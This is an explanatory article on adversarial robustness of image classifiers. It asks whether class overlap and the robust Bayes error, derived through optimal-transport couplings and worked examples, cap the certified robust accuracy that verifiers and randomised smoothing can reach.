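# Does class overlap cap the certified robust accuracy of neural classifiers?

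## What are certified robust accuracy, Bayes error and class overlap?

A neural network that classifies an image correctly can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, and some work on proving that, for a given image, no alteration below a stated size changes the network's answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. On all but the easiest image benchmarks, it remains far below ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argued that better methods cannot close this gap because classes overlap, meaning that some images could belong to more than one class. On their account, this overlap caps the certified robust accuracy of every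 classifier, whatever its design. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, they put the cap at 67.49% when no pixel value may change by more than 2/255 of its range.

### Posteriors and the Bayes error

Classification theory treats each pair of input x and label y as a draw from a probability distribution. The posterior p(k|x) is the probability that the label is k given the input x. If the input determines the label, one posterior is 1 and the others are 0. Classes overlap when the same input can occur with different labels. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. The photograph doesn't contain enough information to tell which animal it shows, and in a large collection of such photographs, some would be of cats and others of dogs.

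A classifier has to give one answer per input, so on an ambiguous input it will sometimes be wrong. The best it can do is to answer with the most probable class, and then it errs with probability 1 − max_k p(k|x). The average of that quantity over all inputs is the Bayes error:

β = E[1 − max_k p(k|x)]

No classifier has a lower expected error on fresh draws from the same distribution. Take a world with only three possible inputs and two classes:

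| Input | Share of all inputs | Posterior of "cat" | Posterior of "dog" | Best answer | Chance that it is wrong | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | cat | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | cat | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The Bayes error here is 11%, so the best possible accuracy is 89%. With two classes, the best classifier's chance of error at each input is the smaller of the two posteriors, so Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, can interpret the Bayes error as the average label uncertainty. Inputs b and c have uncertain labels and make up half of all inputs, but the Bayes error is only 11% because the best classifier is wrong one time in ten on an input with a 90/10 split. The share of inputs with uncertain labels can therefore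 be several times larger than the Bayes error.

The Bayes error depends only on the data distribution, not on any network trained on it. It is hard to measure because a typical dataset contains each photograph once, with one label, which isn't enough to determine the posteriors (the probability of each class given the image). Ushio and colleagues remark that only an oracle would know them, so any figure for a real benchmark is an estimate.

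### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Robustness also concerns inputs near the ones drawn from the data distribution. The perturbation set of an input x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the adversary may make. The norm defines how that change is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. In two dimensions, the L∞ set is a square and the L2 set is a disc.

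A robustness figure means little without both the radius and the norm, because the norms differ greatly in the thousands of dimensions of an image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from 256 brightness levels to the range from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 2/255 lets the adversary change every number by up to two levels. Changing them all by two levels moves the image an L2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. An adversary with an L2 radius of 0.43 could instead change a single number by about 110 levels.

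Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of labelled inputs (x, y) for which the classifier gives the label y everywhere in the perturbation set of x, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Since x lies in its own perturbation set, robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. A classifier can have low robust accuracy even if perturbations never change its output. For example, one that labels every image "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. The definition uses the original input's label y for every perturbed input x′, even if a person would label x′ differently.

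The perturbation set of a single image contains far too many points to test them all, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

Researchers use attacks to bound robust accuracy from above. An attack searches the perturbation set for an x′ that the classifier gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss and moves the result back into the set whenever it leaves. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight for which PGD found no misclassified perturbation in 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive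 search of the same set then found a perturbed eight that the network classified as a two. Such misses have inflated many published results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

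From below come proofs. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled inputs for which someone has proved the robustness property. A valid proof implies that the property holds, while the property can hold without anyone having a proof. Hence, on the same test images and at the same radius and norm,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, can be close together. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for L∞ radius 2/255 that has 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified, so its robust accuracy on the test images lies within a range of a little over three points. The bounds are much further apart for their "teacher" network, which was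 trained on adversarial examples alone and reaches 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% under AutoAttack. They put its certified accuracy at about zero, but the evidence is thin: their verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. We cannot tell from these measurements whether the teacher's true robust accuracy is close to 72% or much lower.

### Deterministic certificates

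There are two families of certificates. In the first, a verifier analyzes the network's computations and returns a deterministic proof. The network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the verifier's task as finding the smallest margin, defined as the score of the true class y minus the score of a rival class k, anywhere in the perturbation set. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival class, the network is robust at that input.

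Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time can explode as networks grow. The cheap alternative is to compute a number that is certainly no larger than the minimum and to hope that it is still positive. Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues studied, does this layer by layer:

1. Replace each input value by an interval, from x − ε to x + ε.
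2. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, send the vector of interval midpoints μ to Wμ + b and the vector of half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the last layer, compare the lowest possible score of the true class with the highest possible score of each rival.

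Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds are loose because it doesn't track which quantities vary together. Suppose an input value of 0.5 may vary by 0.1, two hidden units each copy it, and the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The copies always cancel, so the true margin is always 0.1 and the network is robust. But interval arithmetic allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, which gives a lower bound of −0.1 and no certificate. Methods that can fail to certify a robust input are called incomplete.

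Certified training reduces the looseness by including a bound on the worst loss within ε in the training objective, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is fairly tight. Gowal and colleagues used this method to raise the best certified accuracy of a single network on CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%. More recent methods mix interval bounds with adversarial examples during training, then use a stronger verifier to certify the trained network.

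That stronger verifier is usually a complete one, which, given enough time, either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound. If the bound is inconclusive, it picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit passes its input through and one where it outputs zero. The unit is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds, and the verifier repeats the process on both cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual practice of training with loose interval bounds, because they are easier to optimise, and verifying with tighter linear bounds.

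Certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier and its time limit, because images that time out don't count as certified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained for L∞ radius 2/255, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The smaller network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images timing out. The wider one has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. If every timed-out image were robust, the robust accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the network with the lower certified accuracy could be the more robust of the two.

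### Randomised smoothing

The second family gives up on analysing the network and builds a new classifier around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, ask f for its answer, and repeat; g(x) is the answer that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within L2 distance

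R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

Suppose there are only two classes and f answers "cat" on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. An adversary who shifts x by δ shifts the noisy copies by δ too. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share of "cat" answers drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius the formula gives when p_B = 1 − p_A. Because this worst case can occur, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

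The argument doesn't depend on the size or architecture of f, so the method works for networks far beyond what complete verifiers can handle. On ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at L2 radius 0.5. However, the base network has to handle heavy noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that in practice this means training it on noisy images.

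The other limitation is that p_A is unknown. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower bound in the formula, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Sampling also limits the certified radius, which stays just below 4σ even if f gives the same answer on all 100,000 copies.

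### Why a ceiling on robust accuracy binds every certifier

The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach for a given distribution, norm and ε. The ceiling on robust accuracy is one minus this error. At ε = 0, inputs cannot be perturbed, so the robust Bayes error equals the ordinary Bayes error. At larger ε, classes can also overlap at radius ε. For example, if a cat picture and a dog picture lie within 2ε of each other, the image halfway between them is within ε of both and could have come from either. This can happen even when the label of every original picture is certain.

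If the data distribution alone implies a ceiling of C on robust accuracy, then C also limits certified accuracy. For any classifier and any sound certifier, certified accuracy is at most the classifier's robust accuracy, which is at most C. A tighter bound or a longer time limit can therefore raise certified accuracy only up to the classifier's robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier f with another classifier g, but g also assigns labels to inputs, so C applies to it too.

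Low certified accuracy does not prove that the data impose a limit. The teacher network of Melis and colleagues has a certified accuracy near zero for reasons related to the verifier. Slow progress in certified scores does not prove a limit either, and evidence for a ceiling has to come from the data distribution.

Small discrepancies between a published score and a proposed ceiling can come from sampling error or from the verifier. The ceiling applies to the whole distribution, but the score comes from a finite test set; with 10,000 images and a score around 66%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Verifiers also have bugs, and many assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run in rounded arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from a single case for the winner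 to 955 for an early prototype.

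## How does overlap limit the robust accuracy of every classifier?

A ceiling that comes from the data has to hold for every classifier at once, including those nobody has built. To derive one, fix the adversary's behaviour and leave the classifier open. Take any rule for perturbing inputs that never moves an input by more than ε, and apply it to the whole data distribution. A classifier that is robust at (x, y) still answers y wherever the rule puts x. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most its plain accuracy on the perturbed data, which in turn is at most one minus the Bayes error of those data. Hence, for every such rule,

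robust Bayes error ≥ Bayes error of the perturbed data.

The argument holds for any classifier. The remaining step is to find a rule for perturbing the inputs that makes the classes as hard to tell apart as possible.

### Leaving inputs alone, or moving them at random

The weakest rule leaves every input unchanged, so the perturbed data are the same as the original data and the robust Bayes error is at least the ordinary Bayes error β. In the three-input world above, β is 11%, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 89%, whatever the radius and norm. But if every input determines its label, β is zero and this bound doesn't limit robust accuracy, however close together the classes are.

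Another rule adds random noise: it draws a displacement δ from a fixed distribution inside the perturbation set, independently of the input and its label, and replaces x with x + δ. This turns the data distribution into the blurred distribution, on which Zhang and Sun base their bounds. The robust Bayes error is at least the Bayes error of the blurred distribution, because a classifier that withstands every displacement within ε also withstands a random one. This argument requires the noise to stay inside the set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy copies land outside the set, where a classifier that is robust within ε may well fail.

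Blurring never weakens the bound. Any classifier for blurred inputs can also be used on the original data by adding the noise first, and its error will be the same. The blurred Bayes error is therefore at least β.

In many dimensions, though, blurring may add almost no overlap. For example, a cat picture and a dog picture might have 3,072 colour values each and differ by 0.2ε in every value. An adversary with L∞ radius ε can move both to their midpoint, where every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Blurring with uniform noise instead spreads each picture over a box with sides of length 2ε. The two boxes share 90% of their extent in each dimension but only 0.9³⁰⁷² of their volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so a blurred picture could almost never have come from either original.

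### Moving the classes towards each other

Random noise is a weak attack because it is as likely to push a cat picture away from the dogs as towards them. The adversary in the definition of robust accuracy knows the label y, so it can choose the direction. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) therefore gives the adversary a separate random rule for each label. The adversary draws x′ from a distribution that may depend on both x and y, as long as x′ stays within ε of x. The lower bound still holds, since a classifier that is robust at (x, y) also labels every such x′ correctly. But the Bayes error of the perturbed data can now be far higher, because the adversary can move cat and dog pictures towards each other.

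Suppose there are two equally likely classes and the adversary turns their distributions into q₀ and q₁. The Bayes error of the perturbed data is then

½ (1 − TV(q₀, q₁)),

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that q₀ and q₁ give to the same set of inputs. It is 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all and 0 if they are identical. The adversary wants to make it as small as possible. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the smallest distance it can reach, when it may move both classes, is the solution of a matching problem between the original classes.

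### Pairing examples across classes

The matching problem gives the ceiling exactly. Let x come from one class and x′ from the other, and let d(x, x′) be their distance in the adversary's norm. For two equally likely classes,

robust Bayes error = ½ (1 − min P(d(x, x′) > 2ε)),

where the minimum runs over all couplings of the two classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this result for general perturbation sets, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof for distances. It belongs to the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way of turning one distribution into another. Here a pair costs nothing if its members lie within 2ε of each other and 1 if they don't.

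A coupling pairs examples from one class with examples from the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution of x and x′ in which x follows the distribution of the first class and x′ follows that of the second. With a thousand cat pictures and a thousand dog pictures, we can find a best coupling by pairing each cat picture with a different dog picture so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart.

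A classifier can be robustly right about at most one member of a close pair. It has to give a single label to the image halfway between a close cat and dog. If that label is "cat", the adversary can move the dog there and cause an error, and if it is "dog", the adversary can do the same with the cat. So if 300 of the thousand pairs are close, every classifier makes at least 300 errors on the 2,000 pictures, or 15%. The formula gives the same number, ½(1 − 0.7).

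The limit depends on each example having only one partner. Suppose the inputs are numbers and ε is 0.5, with cats at 0, 1 and 6 and dogs at 0.5, 3 and 9. The dog at 0.5 lies within 2ε = 1 of two cats, but a classifier can answer "cat" within ε of both cats and misclassify only that dog. In any one-to-one pairing, at least two of the three pairs are more than 1 apart, so the formula gives ½(1 − 2/3), or one error in six examples. The ordinary Bayes error is zero because no number occurs with both labels.

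This argument proves only that the robust error can't be lower than the formula's value. For finite collections, the König–Egerváry theorem, which Bhagoji and colleagues describe as essentially equivalent to their result, shows that some classifier achieves that value. If we draw a line between every cat and every dog within 2ε of each other, then by the theorem the largest number of lines that share no endpoints equals the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no lines. After we remove those examples, the perturbation sets of the remaining cats no longer meet those of the remaining dogs, so some classifier is robustly right about all the remaining examples and errs only on the removed ones.

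Pydi and Jog apply similar reasoning to continuous distributions. Let B be the set of inputs x for which the classifier answers "dog" everywhere within ε of x. An adversary can then make the classifier misclassify every cat within 2ε of B by pushing that cat to a point where the answer is "dog". Robust accuracy is thus at most half the sum of the share of dogs in B and the share of cats more than 2ε from B. A classifier that answers "dog" within ε of B and "cat" everywhere else does at least this well. A theorem by Strassen then implies that the best choice of B and the best coupling give the same number.

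At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error, β. A pair then counts as close only if both members are the same input. If the classes have densities p₀ and p₁, the largest possible share of such pairs is the area common to both curves, ∫ min(p₀(x), p₁(x)) dx, and the formula gives half of it. The Bayes error is the integral of the input density, (p₀ + p₁)/2, times the smaller posterior, min(p₀, p₁)/(p₀ + p₁), which is also half the common area.

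If two classes are equally likely and some coupling pairs every example of one with an example of the other at most 2ε away, no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. If the classes aren't equally likely, part of the more likely class has no partner. The robust Bayes error is then the largest amount of probability that can be matched between the classes at distances of at most 2ε.

### A worked example with two bell curves

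Suppose each input is a single number, and the two equally likely classes, upper and lower, follow normal distributions with means +2 and −2 and standard deviation 1. The best ordinary classifier predicts "upper" for inputs above zero and "lower" for inputs below. It misclassifies an upper-class input that falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−2) = 2.28%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By symmetry, the error on the lower class is the same, so β is 2.28%.

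If the adversary can move each input by up to ε, the same classifier is robustly right about an upper-class input only if the input is above ε, so its robust error is Φ(ε − 2). No classifier does better when ε is at most 2, because the adversary can shift every upper-class input down by ε and every lower-class input up by ε. The shifted classes are bell curves around 2 − ε and −(2 − ε), and their Bayes error, which is a lower bound on every classifier's robust error, is also Φ(ε − 2). More generally, Pydi and Jog proved that for two bell curves with equal standard deviation σ, the robust Bayes error is Φ((ε − m)/σ) for ε up to m, where m is half the distance between the means.

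| ε | Bayes error after uniform noise of ±ε | Largest share of pairs within 2ε | Robust Bayes error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 4.55% | 2.28% | 97.72% |
| 0.5 | 2.73% | 13.36% | 6.68% | 93.32% |
| 1 | 4.15% | 31.73% | 15.87% | 84.13% |
| 2 | 9.97% | 100% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The shares of close pairs come from a coupling that shifts the lower curve up by 2ε along the input axis. Where the shifted curve overlaps the upper curve, the coupling pairs inputs that were exactly 2ε apart. The overlap has area 2Φ(ε − 2), and half of that is the robust Bayes error.

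Uniform noise gives a valid but loose bound. At ε = 0.5, it raises the lower bound from 2.28% to only 2.73%, while the true value is 6.68%. Other noise distributions that ignore the input and its label don't help much. The most damaging one moves each input by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The resulting Bayes error is (Φ(−1.5) + Φ(−2.5))/2 = 3.65%, which is still below 6.68% because half of the moves push inputs away from the other class.

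Dohmatob states a bound that counts only pairs within ε of each other, rather than 2ε. It is valid because the adversary can move one member of such a pair onto the other, but it is weaker because it misses the pairs in which both members have to move. At ε = 1 it gives 6.68%, while the exact value is 15.87%. A bound based on average distance is even weaker in this example. Pydi and Jog derive the lower bound ½(1 − W/2ε), where W is the smallest average distance between partners that any coupling can achieve. Here W is 4, so the bound isn't positive until ε exceeds 2, by which point the exact error has reached 50%.

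The threshold at zero stops being the best choice beyond ε = 2. At ε = 3, its robust error is Φ(1) = 84.13%, while a classifier that always answers "upper" is wrong on only half of the inputs at any radius. Dohmatob uses bell curves with equal variance to warn against confusing the robust Bayes error with the robust error of the best ordinary classifier.

In more dimensions, the two can differ at very small radii. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the Gaussian case for general norms. Suppose the features are independent with standard deviation 1, and feature i has mean +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with every μᵢ positive. An L∞ adversary can move each mean towards zero by up to ε, which makes every feature with μᵢ ≤ ε uninformative. The robust Bayes error is Φ(−α), where α² is the sum of (μᵢ − ε)² over the remaining features.

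In an example with one strong feature with mean 2 and 2,100 weak ones with mean 0.1, α is 5 and the Bayes error without an adversary is about 3 in 10 million. An L∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 erases all the weak features and reduces the strong one's mean to 1.9, so the robust Bayes error is Φ(−1.9) = 2.87%. The classifier with the best clean accuracy uses all 2,101 features and has a robust error of about 22%. So even when the Bayes error is near zero, the ceiling on robust accuracy can be noticeably below 100%, and the classifier that reaches it may be quite different from the one with the best clean accuracy.

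Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the optimal robust classifier for L2 perturbations and correlated features. It is linear with weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where μ is the vector of means, Σ the covariance matrix, I the identity matrix and τ a number that rises from zero as the perturbation radius grows. Kumano also proved that a simplified transformer, trained on perturbed inputs from many such problems, approaches the robust Bayes error, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve, on new problems of this kind as the amount of data grows.

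### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a single perturbed input could have come from several examples at once, and pairs no longer describe every conflict. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, compute the ceiling for any finite dataset as follows:

1. List every set of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets have a point in common.
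2. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels example v correctly under the worst perturbation.
3. For each set on the list, require that its q_v add up to at most 1, because at the common point the probabilities of all classes add up to 1.
4. Maximise the sum of p_v q_v over all examples, where p_v is the share of example v in the data. The maximum is the ceiling.

The q_v can be fractions because Dai and colleagues allow randomised classifiers, which assign a probability to each class and draw their answer after the adversary has chosen x′. Randomising can raise robust accuracy when there are three classes, but not when there are two, because some deterministic classifier is then just as good.

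Suppose three equally common examples, one from each class, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and the adversary has L2 radius ε. If the sides are longer than √3 ε but no longer than 2ε, every two of the three discs overlap, but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right about only one example, an accuracy of one third. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two candidate classes in each overlap, which gives an accuracy of one half. If the sides are at most √3 ε, all three discs share a point, and the ceiling is one third even with randomisation. (Dai and colleagues print the corresponding formulas as losses, but by their own linear program they are accuracies.)

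Under the L∞ norm, the perturbation sets are boxes. If every pair of boxes overlaps, all of them share a common point, because the same is true of intervals on a line, so the arrangement with three pairwise overlaps and no common point is impossible. Randomisation can still help. Suppose five equally common examples from three classes form a ring in which each example's box overlaps only those of its two neighbours, and neighbours always differ in class. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right on only two of the five, or 40%, while one that tosses a coin between the two classes wherever boxes overlap achieves 50%.

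A ceiling for randomised classifiers also holds for deterministic ones, including ordinary networks. It is easier to compute relative to the size of the list of conflicts, because it is the solution of a linear program, whereas finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard with three or more classes. But the list can be enormous. Ten classes with 5,000 images each give about 10³⁷ candidate sets to check for conflicts.

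Dai and colleagues therefore also solve smaller versions of the program, with constraints only for pairs of examples or only for sets of up to three or four. Leaving out constraints can only raise the computed maximum, so the result is still a valid upper limit on robust accuracy. However, the pairs-only version never gives a limit below 50%, because setting every q_v to one half satisfies all its constraints, even though the true limit for ten equally common classes can be as low as 10%.

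García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, cover continuous distributions too. Weight the distribution of each class k by the share of the data that belongs to it, and let the adversary move its inputs by up to ε, which gives a new density q_k. On the perturbed data, the best classifier picks the class with the largest q_k at each input, so its accuracy is the integral of that largest value. The adversary's best choice then gives the ceiling exactly:

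ceiling = min ∫ max_k q_k(x) dx,

where the minimum runs over all permitted moves. Label-dependent perturbation thus determines the ceiling for any number of classes, not just for two. García Trillos and colleagues also show that the adversary's problem reduces to forming groups of at most K examples from different classes, where K is the number of classes.

The adversary can sometimes force more errors by pairing examples than by bringing all K classes together. Suppose three examples from different classes can be perturbed to the same point, and each also has a neighbour from another class that is close to no other example. Moving the three examples to that point forces two errors, while pairing each with its own neighbour forces three. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends multiclass lower bounds from the error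 rate to other loss functions.

A bound in the opposite direction guarantees a high ceiling when the classes are well separated. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, restate a theorem by Pal and colleagues for L2 perturbations. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its examples, and at most a share γ of its examples lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. In the bell-curve example at ε = 0.5, the best regions lie above 0.5 and below −0.5, and the theorem guarantees a robust error of at most about 13.4%, twice the exact value.

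### When an optimal classifier exists

The robust Bayes error is an infimum, the largest number that no classifier's robust error falls below. It limits every classifier even if none attains it. Bhagoji and colleagues state that for two classes some classifier attains it if the inputs form a complete separable metric space, every perturbation set is closed and non-empty, and a tiny change to the input never makes its perturbation set suddenly larger (upper hemicontinuity). Closed balls of fixed radius in ordinary Euclidean space meet all three conditions.

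Defining robust error is also difficult because it is a probability, and only measurable sets have probabilities. If the adversary must move an input by less than ε, the set of inputs it can push into a given region is a union of open balls, so it is open and therefore measurable. If the adversary may also move an input by exactly ε, as in the usual definition, this set can fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family of measurable sets. Pydi and Jog avoid this problem by considering only classifiers for which the region of one class is closed.

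García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, proved that an optimal classifier exists for any number of classes, using only the standard family of measurable sets. They note that earlier existence results for two classes relied on a larger family. The theorem requires every bounded set of inputs to be precompact, meaning that finitely many balls of any given size can cover it. Euclidean space has this property, so the theorem applies to images represented as lists of colour values. With more than two classes, the optimal classifier may have to be randomised. They also proved that an optimal adversary exists, and that neither the classifier nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone.

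## Under what conditions does the ceiling apply?

The ceiling depends on how much of one class lies within 2ε of another. The Bayes error measures only how often the same input occurs with different labels, so it doesn't determine the ceiling by itself. In the label-noise example below, a tenth of all labels differ from the most probable class, but requiring robustness doesn't lower the best possible accuracy. The Bayes error is zero in the touching-classes example because every input determines its label, yet no classifier is robustly correct on more than 80% of inputs.

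### Label noise at every input

Suppose the posterior is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" at every input. The best ordinary classifier always answers "cat", and the Bayes error is 10%. An adversary can't change that answer by moving an input, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 90% at every ε and in every norm. No classifier does better, because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, so the ceiling here is exactly one minus the Bayes error.

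*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves the matching rule for classes of unequal size, which gives the same number. Cats and dogs have the same distribution of inputs, so we can pair every dog with a cat at the same input. Dogs make up 10% of the data, so the robust Bayes error is 10%. A larger ε would allow more distant pairs, but it wouldn't raise the error because every dog is already paired.

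The noise can vary across inputs without robustness lowering the best achievable accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, note that if a two-class posterior never crosses one half, a constant classifier attains the Bayes error at every radius. For example, if the probability of "cat" ranges from 0.55 to 1 across inputs, always predicting "cat" is optimal at every radius.

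### Touching classes with certain labels

Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with the label "lower" below 0.5 and "upper" above it. The input determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can push every input between 0.4 and 0.6 across 0.5, so a classifier that switches its answer at 0.5 has a robust accuracy of 80%.

To show that no classifier does better, we need a coupling whose lower bound equals this classifier's error. We pair each lower input between 0.3 and 0.5 with the upper input 0.2 above it, and pair the rest in any way. The close pairs are exactly 2ε apart and make up 40% of all pairs, so the robust Bayes error is at least ½(1 − 0.6) = 20%. The classifier's error is also 20%, so both the coupling and the classifier are optimal. Pydi and Jog solve other one-dimensional cases the same way, by guessing a coupling and a classifier and checking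 that the bound equals the error.

A poor coupling can fail to show the limit. If we pair the inputs by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on, every pair is 0.5 apart, so at ε = 0.1 no pairs are close and the coupling gives no limit. But pairing by rank does show when the classes become completely indistinguishable. Pydi and Jog proved that, for one-dimensional classes with densities, some coupling makes every pair close exactly when pairing by rank does. In this example that happens at ε = 0.25. The ceiling is 1 − 2ε up to that radius and 50% beyond it.

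Zhang and Sun point out that blurring gives even perfectly separable classes a positive Bayes error, but the resulting bound is as loose here as it was for the bell curves. With uniform noise of ±0.1, the bound is 5%, a quarter of the robust Bayes error.

Dohmatob describes a line of work that derives adversarial examples from a classifier's errors on clean, high-dimensional test data. Bounds based on such arguments give no limit in this example, because the best classifier makes no clean errors and its robust errors come entirely from the position of the classes.

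### Where the best answer changes

The two examples differ in whether the most probable class changes from one place to another. Zhang and colleagues restate an exact identity that separates the sources of error:

robust error = clean error + share of inputs labelled correctly whose answer changes somewhere within ε.

For the best classifier, the sum is 10% + 0% in the label-noise example and 0% + 20% in the touching-classes example.

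Both sources can occur together. Let x again be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, but let the posterior of "upper" be 0.1 below 0.5 and 0.9 above it. Every input then has a 90/10 split, and the Bayes error is 10%. At ε = 0.1, the classifier that switches at 0.5 gets none of the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 robustly right, and it errs on a tenth of the others. Its robust error is 20% + 8% = 28%. This is also the minimum, because a coupling can match 24% of the total probability by shifting lower inputs up by 0.2 and another 4% by pairing inputs in place. The ceiling is therefore 72%, compared with 90% in the label-noise example, although the two distributions have the same Bayes error and the same label uncertainty at every input.

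The ceiling also depends on how many times the label changes. Suppose the input determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. If the label switches every 0.1 along the interval, forming ten stripes, then at ε = 0.05 we can pair each input in an odd-numbered stripe with the input 0.1 above it, which has a different label, and the ceiling is 50%. If the label switches only once, at 0.5, the ceiling at the same radius is 90%.

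A rare class lowers the ceiling only slightly, because a classifier can ignore it and misclassify only its few members. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those between 0.50 and 0.52 are dogs, the rest are cats, and ε = 0.1. To be robustly right about every dog, a classifier has to answer "dog" from 0.40 to 0.62. An adversary can then make it misclassify every cat between 0.30 and 0.72, which is 40% of all inputs. A classifier that always answers "cat" misclassifies only the 2% that are dogs. Zhang and colleagues base their lower bounds on this tradeoff. Where the best answer changes over a short distance, a classifier must either ignore the change and misclassify some unperturbed inputs, or follow it and become vulnerable to attack on both sides.

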